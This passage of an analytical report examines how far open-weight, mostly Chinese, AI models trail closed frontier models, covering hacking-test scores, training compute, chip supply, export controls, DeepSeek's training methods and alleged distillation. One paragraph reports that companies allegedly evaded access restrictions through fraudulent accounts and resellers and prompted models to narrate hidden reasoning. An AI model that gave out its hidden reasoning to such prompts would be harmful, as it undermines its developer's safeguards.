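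Testing effort probably matters less, since AISI thinks its set-up underestimated open-weight models only slightly. But AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, which favours the expensive ones. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6, so the same money would buy two or three attempts with GLM-5.2. Extra attempts can make up for low reliability. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs. The later attempts would be worth much less against an opponent who notices the first failure.

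The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Moonshot AI, which describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kimi K3 scored 33% on a hacking test that Moonshot ran. Three months later, Constantin reported, K3.1 Pro had reached 90.5% before the company deliberately reduced the score. The underlying model could evidently support far more hacking skill than Kimi K3 had in July, but it lacked training, which Moonshot could supply in a few months.

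Moonshot then reduced the model's offensive abilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it was unusual for a launch announcement to explain this openly. By Constantin's account, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the score fell from 90.5% to 81%. The reduction was aimed at writing exploits, which AISI did not test in December, so the match with Mythos 5 on simulated networks is little evidence of how the two models compare at writing them.

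A low hacking score can therefore reflect a developer's decision about what to release. The published Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than a model Moonshot was able to make, and a developer in that position could keep the stronger version for its own use. Tests of public weights show the minimum a trailing developer can do, and they may understate its ability most in hacking, where developers have the most reason to hold something back.

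## The lag in training compute and chips

Moonshot made Kimi far better at hacking in three months, largely by training it more, which takes chips. Analysts can therefore compare developers by inputs such as chips and training compute, as well as by test scores. The frontier here is the largest amount of compute used to train any public model, regardless of its score. A model's compute lag is the time since the frontier first reached the amount used to train that model.

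### Epoch AI's study of 2024

The first careful estimate of the open-weight lag was Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, which shares its title with Ihle's later comparison. As TIME reported in November 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues examined the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They concluded that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

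Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the main example. It matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The frontier must have reached that level of compute some time after GPT-4, so Llama's compute lag was less than 16 months. Compute and benchmarks therefore gave broadly similar lags in 2024.

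The lags in capability and training compute have since diverged. On Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), open-weight models have trailed by an average of only three or four months, though the index and the 2024 study measure lag differently. Meanwhile, the leading open-weight developers have used less compute than Meta did. Epoch AI estimates that the strong open-weight models DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI released in 2025 each took between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly an eighth of Llama's total.

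### Kimi K2.5's two lags

The two kinds of lag can differ widely, as they do for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. The compute figures below, except Llama's, are Epoch AI's estimates and carry Epoch's confidence labels.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's figure | 128 |
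| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148 |

The first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K2.5 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 173 days earlier. Kimi's capability lag was therefore just under six months, even under the strict rule that ignores statistical ties.

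GPT-4 used 3.6 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and came out 34 months earlier. Kimi K2.5 was therefore at least 34 months behind in compute, compared with six months in capability. The compute lag would be longer if a model older than GPT-4 had also used more than Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points above GPT-4 on the ECI with less training compute, because developers have learned to get much more out of each operation. There was a similar improvement among open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the Llama model an ECI of 128, 20 points below Kimi K2.5, which came out 18 months later and used less than a sixth of the compute.

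### How good the compute estimates are

Kimi K2.5's figure is fairly solid because Moonshot disclosed what went into the model. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the earlier model K2, each token passes through 32 billion parameters and the main stage of training used 15.5 trillion tokens. AgentWiki reports another 15 trillion tokens of text and images for K2.5. The 6 × N × D rule then gives:

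6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This almost exactly matches Epoch AI's number. It may be somewhat low, since it seems to leave out the later training stage in which a model practises tasks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on K2, Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% more than K2's main training stage. But adding 40% to K2.5's training compute would still leave it well below GPT-4's.

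The data for this comparison are weaker for closed models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of what drives model performance, reports that one difficulty was the scarcity of parameter and token counts for large proprietary models. It also excludes reasoning models, because its data do not capture the compute they use while reasoning.

Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training compute at more than seven times GPT-5's and 86 times Kimi K2.5's, yet Grok 4 scored lower than both. Either xAI gained little from its compute or the estimates are badly off, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Epoch AI's May data give no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

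Kimi K3 is harder to place than K2.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, shows that 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token. Without a token count, the rule gives only a range:

| Assumption about Kimi K3's training data | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | half |
| Enough tokens to equal GPT-4's compute | 34 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | equal |
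| As many tokens per active parameter as K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | one and a half times |

The last row is plausible because developers have been training models on more data relative to model size. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has roughly tripled each year since 2022.

On the lowest assumption about how much training data it used, Kimi K3's compute lag in July 2026 was at least 40 months, counting from GPT-4. On the highest, it was still about two years or more, since Llama 3.1 405B had used more compute in July 2024. Kimi K3's capability lag on the ECI was about five months by scaling01's estimate, so its compute lag was much longer on either assumption.

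Moonshot AI says changes in the model's design, training and data also made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Multiplying training compute by efficiency gives effective compute, which is a better guide to capability than training compute alone. If Kimi K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, it used 3.3 times the compute and, by Moonshot's own efficiency figure, had about eight times the effective compute.

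Reports about the size of closed models are less reliable. scaling01 cites estimates of around 3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and a rumour of 10 trillion for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if these figures are right, they are of limited use for estimating compute, which depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token. Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters per token, and a closed model of the same total size might use a much larger or smaller share.

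### Chips for training and chips for use

The final training run uses only part of a developer's chips. Epoch AI notes that developers with little compute also find it harder to run experiments and serve many users. A company could have enough chips to train a strong model once but too few to test many ideas beforehand or run many copies afterwards.

A capability lag doesn't measure how many copies of a model each developer can run. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has ten times as many chips. That developer can run ten times as many agents at once, so it has an advantage even though the lag is zero. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this case in a section titled "10x More AI Workers," which argues that American policy focuses too much on preventing China from matching American models.

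The number of copies also depends on how much computation the model needs per token. If one model needs half as much as another, the same chips can run about twice as many copies. A trailing developer can offset part of a chip shortage with an efficient model, but fully offsetting a tenfold shortage would require a model that needs a tenth as much computation per token.

### Where the chips are

Bogaart and colleagues report, from Epoch AI's data on chip imports, that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

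The ratio implies a rough lag. The capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the American stock of chips grew at the same rate, it was a seventh of its present size about 26 months ago, which would put China about that far behind. This is only an illustration, since the two countries' stocks may have grown at different rates.

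China's own chip industry is further behind. Huawei is the country's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

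Counting chips by country is seriously limited, however, because developers can rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's.

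For comparison, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they equal about 690,000 H100s. If the press figure is right, Chinese companies could use more computing capacity through foreign clouds than all of those chips provide.

### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

National totals are a poor measure of how much computing capacity a single Chinese developer could concentrate in one place. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the largest AI data centres in China, which Huawei has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

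Cottier and Bye worked mostly from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can draw. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. That left four buildings able to power 286 megawatts of equipment. Three of the four appeared to be running, based on water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans were turning.

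They estimated which chips were inside by matching each building's opening date to Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after they were sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

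Horinger reached this size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's history of the largest sites, the largest in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 by early September 2024, so Horinger was about two years behind. If Horinger's size were at the top of the confidence interval, the lag would be about 18 months, since the largest site had reached 200,000 by February 2025. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but this would not change the lag much.

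The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. The world record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a level the record passed three years earlier.

Horinger is nevertheless large enough to train a strong model. Its chips have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. If a Chinese developer had the whole site to itself and achieved 15% of that speed, which allows for slower 16-bit arithmetic and time lost moving data between chips, Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations would take about three days and GPT-5's estimated total about a month. Chinese companies' training runs are probably small more because of competing uses for their chips, and the chips' quality, than because they lack a large enough site.

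The disadvantage is plainer when the same chips run a finished model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token for Kimi K3. If Horinger ran only Kimi K3, at 10% of its peak speed, it could run about 1.5 million copies, each producing 50 tokens a second. Colossus 2 could run more than 20 million at the same efficiency. The 10% and 50-token figures are guesses, but they do not affect the 14-to-1 ratio.

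That ratio may even overstate how well Horinger compares. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer chips can improve more at running models than their raw speed suggests, so Epoch AI has built a separate index for running models. Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

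### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, American export controls mainly restricted where advanced chips could be shipped, so Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. A US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

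The change could greatly affect the open-weight lag, because Moonshot has released several of the leading open-weight models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times article from the same month, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres.

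The lag grows between releases, so slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot made all the leading open-weight models and each was three months behind the frontier on release day, releasing one every twelve months instead of every six would raise the average lag from six months to nine. In practice, other developers' releases would fill some of the gaps, but Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are also Chinese and subject to the same rule.

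Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes Chinese developers as having relied on three American resources: rented chips, smuggled Nvidia chips, and the outputs of American models. Washington and the American labs moved against all three in November. Parekh depicts the American lead growing from 3–6 months to 9 months.

It is too early to see any such effect in the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out when the rule took effect, and developers may have trained parts of their next models before then. The rule requires licences for rentals rather than banning them, so its effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants and whether it can find out who is using the chips. ChinaTalk argues that even enforcing the existing controls would require cloud companies to identify their customers. Developers who lose access can still train on Huawei's chips,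 but at a higher cost and while competing for a much smaller supply.

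## How trailing developers catch up

Chinese developers use far less training compute than leading American developers, but their models reach similar scores within months. DeepSeek is the best-documented case because it published detailed accounts of how it built V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025).

### DeepSeek V3 and the $5.6 million figure

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

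DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones, and kept its chips calculating while they exchanged data. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and gave this account of the cost:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
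| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. DeepSeek states that the total also excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, methods and data. It covers only V3, not the reinforcement learning that produced R1. The total is therefore the cost of one successful training run and isn't comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

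The 2.8 million hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million hours. V3 was cheap to train, but it still fit the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its compute.

V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. On the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5.

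### R1 and OpenAI's first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek later produced similar behaviour with a fairly simple method, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from V3's base model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward r for a correct answer in the right format, and DeepSeek then compared it with the rest of its group:

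advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can develop its own way of reasoning.

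Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. But the answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 further training examples and a second round of reinforcement learning.

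R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and matched it on several tests. Shares in AI companies fell sharply but soon recovered. Epoch AI wrote that month that R1 rivalled the full version of o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

R1 was still weaker in several ways. On the four reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used, it scored 12.1 points below the first closed reasoning model. It could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek also reports that R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering, where each attempt takes so long to check that the company had done little reinforcement learning. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. OpenAI had also announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, a month before R1 came out.

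### DeepSeek's later releases in 2025

An updated R1 closed the 12-point gap in May 2025, but by then o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had advanced the frontier. CAISI's September evaluation covered both versions of R1 and the newer V3.1. The gaps were narrower on question answering and some knowledge tests than on practical tasks, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST described the DeepSeek models as behind American ones on cost as well as performance, which is surprising because DeepSeek is known for low prices.

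V3.2, from December 2025, was at least five months behind on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), because Grok 4 had scored slightly higher in July. The lag did not shrink rapidly after R1, which had been 130 days behind.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the argument. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted how often Kimi K3 beat each of the leading American models:

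| Closed model | Days before Kimi K3 | Benchmarks on which Kimi K3 was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 30 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 19 of 35 |

Kimi K3 also led a public ranking for building web pages. It matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research. Cloutier and colleagues contrast it with R1 because Kimi K3 could do many of the paid coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

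The main objection is to Moonshot's choice of tests. Of the 35 tests, 24 measured vision or work as an agent. scaling01 found that none covered hacking, long documents, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. Even on these tests, Kimi K3 scored below Fable 5 more often than above it. Its lag ranged from about a month and a half on the Intelligence Index to about five months on the ECI. British and American testers found it well behind on hacking.

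scaling01 also doubts that Kimi K3 was especially efficient. A remark by the head of the coding company Cursor suggests that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, little more than half of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3 also tended to need more reasoning to reach an answer. It had caught up on some kinds of coding, partly through size, but the evidence did not support a claim that China had caught up in general.

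### Methods, staff and proof that something works

A trailing developer can save compute by inventing more efficient methods of its own. DeepSeek's V3 compresses the data it stores about earlier text, so it needs less memory while it runs. The company first tested this design on an earlier model, V2.

Trailing developers also learn from published research. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives the reward rule, the number of attempts per problem and many of the training settings, so a competitor could try the same method. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese "ecosystem" in which many companies deliberately share ideas and build on one another's work. Lambert thinks good methods therefore spread faster there than among the secretive American companies.

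Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. A leader can therefore gain from its followers' research, which makes it harder for the followers to overtake it.

Some knowledge moves with people. Lambert says it is normal in Silicon Valley for employees of rival companies to discuss technical secrets with friends. New staff also know what their last employer tried, including unpublished failures, and DeepSeek's paper marks at least three of R1's contributors as having left. Employees can also take secrets illegally. American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

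Followers also save effort by knowing that a capability is achievable. Before o1-preview, a company could not be sure that heavy investment in reasoning would succeed. After its release, OpenAI's rivals knew that it would, even though they didn't have OpenAI's method. If a leader has to test ten expensive ideas to find one that works, a follower who can tell which one worked avoids most of that cost. scaling01 lists this among the likely reasons for the fast progress of Chinese developers. It also fits the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

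### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to improve V3's reasoning and trained several much smaller models on R1's output.

Chinese researchers have openly described using American models to train Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer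 told Reuters that the method was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be reused many times.

Through distillation, a trailing developer could get a whole set of worked examples for the later stages of training from a few billion tokens of a stronger model's output, but it would still need its own base model and the compute to train it. R1's set of 804,745 training examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. That is only about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 learned from in its main stage of training.

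Distillation also makes the follower dependent on the leader. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. A student model can improve on its teacher through further training, but a developer that depends on distillation would lose this help if the leader stopped giving outsiders access to its models.

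### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

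American developers restrict such use in their terms of service, and some do not offer their models in China at all. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly got around these restrictions. They opened fraudulent accounts and bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also asked models to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer, to obtain reasoning that the developer keeps hidden. When one route closed, their systems automatically switched to another.

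SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of using distilled data for V3 and R1. They called the $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it left out the true cost of acquiring those data. They also said Moonshot had used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The release dates limit what some of these claims can explain. Most of the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original R1 in January 2025, so they could only have helped later DeepSeek models. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and took the model offline for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly for most of it.

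The original R1 may have benefited from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of the main training stage. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. However, R1-Zero's mathematics score rose during reinforcement learning, which shows that DeepSeek also had an effective method of its own.

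The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended the technique but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they promised nothing specific.

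Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. The same official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February 2026, Lambert attributed a large part of the open-weight developers' progress to constant distillation, but expected it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

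scaling01 looked for the effect in the pace of progress. From about the autumn of 2025, Chinese developers' scores on the Intelligence Index rose faster than American ones, even after a correction for the difficulty of gaining points near the top of the scale. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could easier imitation, training towards the index's tests or the choice to look only at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. scaling01 does not consider it a good way to date the start of distillation.

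This evidence best fits the view that distillation is one factor among several. Counts of accounts and tokens show how hard the companies tried to obtain American output, but not how much worse their models would be without it. A successful crackdown would be more informative, because if American companies blocked distillation and the lag barely changed, distillation was not the main way the companies were catching up. The American agencies suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves.

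### A simple model of the lag

A simple formula with round numbers can illustrate how much help a follower needs. It assumes that a model's capability depends only on effective compute.

Let the leader's training compute grow at a continuous rate g per year and the efficiency of its methods at a rate a. The follower always has 1/k of the leader's compute and learns each method d years late. If both quantities start at 1, then at time t:

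leader's effective compute = e^(gt) × e^(at)

follower's effective compute = (1/k) × e^(gt) × e^(a(t − d))

The lag L is how far back one must go for the leader to have had what the follower has now. Setting the follower's value at time t equal to the leader's at time t − L, and taking logarithms, gives:

L = (ln k + a·d) / (g + a)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so g = ln 4 = 1.39 and a = ln 3 = 1.10. A follower with a tenth of the compute that learns every method at once has a lag of 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

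| Assumption | Lag |
|---|---|
| Starting case: a tenth of the compute, no delay in methods | 11 months |
| Each method arrives six months late | 14 months |
| A seventh of the compute, about China's share of AI chips relative to America's | 9 months |
| A hundredth of the compute | 22 months |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7.5 months |
| Effective compute grows a thousandfold a year instead of twelvefold | 4 months |

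In the formula, the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so cutting the follower's compute from a tenth to a hundredth of the leader's only doubles the lag, rather than multiplying it by ten. Lambert was surprised that open-weight models stayed so close to the leaders with far fewer resources, and suggests that a relationship like this may be part of the reason.

Even so, the formula does not produce a four-month lag from plausible growth rates. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a factor of 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3 in four months. To stay four months behind, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to get about 4.4 times as much out of each operation as the leader does, and sustain that advantage.

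The same puzzle arises with real estimates for Kimi K2.5. Released 173 days after GPT-5, it came close to matching that model's ECI score with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they would have become only 1.7 times as efficient in that time, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. Part of that factor may be error, because the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

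Distillation could account for some of the missing factor, because the follower benefits from the leader's training without repeating all of it. The follower may also have developed better methods of its own. Public tests may overstate the follower's performance, in which case the missing factor could be much smaller. If the lag is eight to ten months, as Ihle found on private benchmarks, a follower with a tenth of the compute needs an efficiency advantage of only 1.3 to 1.9 times.

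As with time horizons, a shorter lag does not always mean a stronger follower. In both the first and last rows of the table, the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and the lag falls from 11 months to four only because everyone is progressing faster.

### Whether capabilities spread or converge

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The "access effect" lets more developers afford a given level of capability, and the "performance effect" lets every developer get more capability for the same money. A large investor therefore reaches a new capability first. Smaller investors reach it later, but by then the large investor has used the same improvements to move further ahead.

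With the numbers above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would need ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone. On this account, trailing developers eventually reach any particular capability the leader has, including dangerous ones, but the leader stays ahead.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage will itself shrink. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, and assume that it falls with effective compute C:

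loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

More compute cannot reduce a model's loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The leader approaches this floor first and has little left to gain, while the trailing developer keeps improving. By the paper's formula, the leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then declines.

The difference in loss shrinks, but the lag in time does not. The figures below follow from their growth rates, starting from the moment when both developers spend $1,000:

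| Years later | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

After 15 years, the meek developer's lag in time is longer than ever, but its gap in loss is smaller than at any point since the first months. The two measures therefore support opposite conclusions about whether it is catching up. DeepSeek and Moonshot are better placed than this developer because their budgets also grow.

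The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had drawn closer to the best ones on a test of broad knowledge. When they used model size as a rough measure of training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, but they call those data inconclusive.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same authors and two colleagues, shows that whether the meek developer catches up with the leader depends on the measure. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a benchmark, the two must eventually converge. If it has no maximum, they converge only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Time horizons have no maximum and rise faster than that, so the leader's advantage on them persists.

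Even for the same skill, how much a better model helps can depend on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so once cheap models are correct nearly every time, better ones make little difference. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and always benefits from a stronger model. A gap in reliability can also look small or large depending on how it is measured. Two models that succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time look almost equal on a benchmark, but the first fails ten times as often. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

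Gaps also persist on Epoch AI's index, since Fogelson and colleagues note that capability on such a scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A follower that keeps a fixed fraction of the leader's compute would stay a fixed number of points behind. A follower with a fixed budget would fall further behind every year, even as it closed in on the leader on each individual benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their result holds for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from their own attempts instead of from human text. They also make an exception for direct competition, where a system with slightly lower loss can look for situations that its rival handles badly and may win far more often than the difference in loss suggests. This advantage could shrink again at very high levels of compute, but only in contests where both sides can approach perfect play.

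## Gaps among the leading labs and the effect of unreleased models

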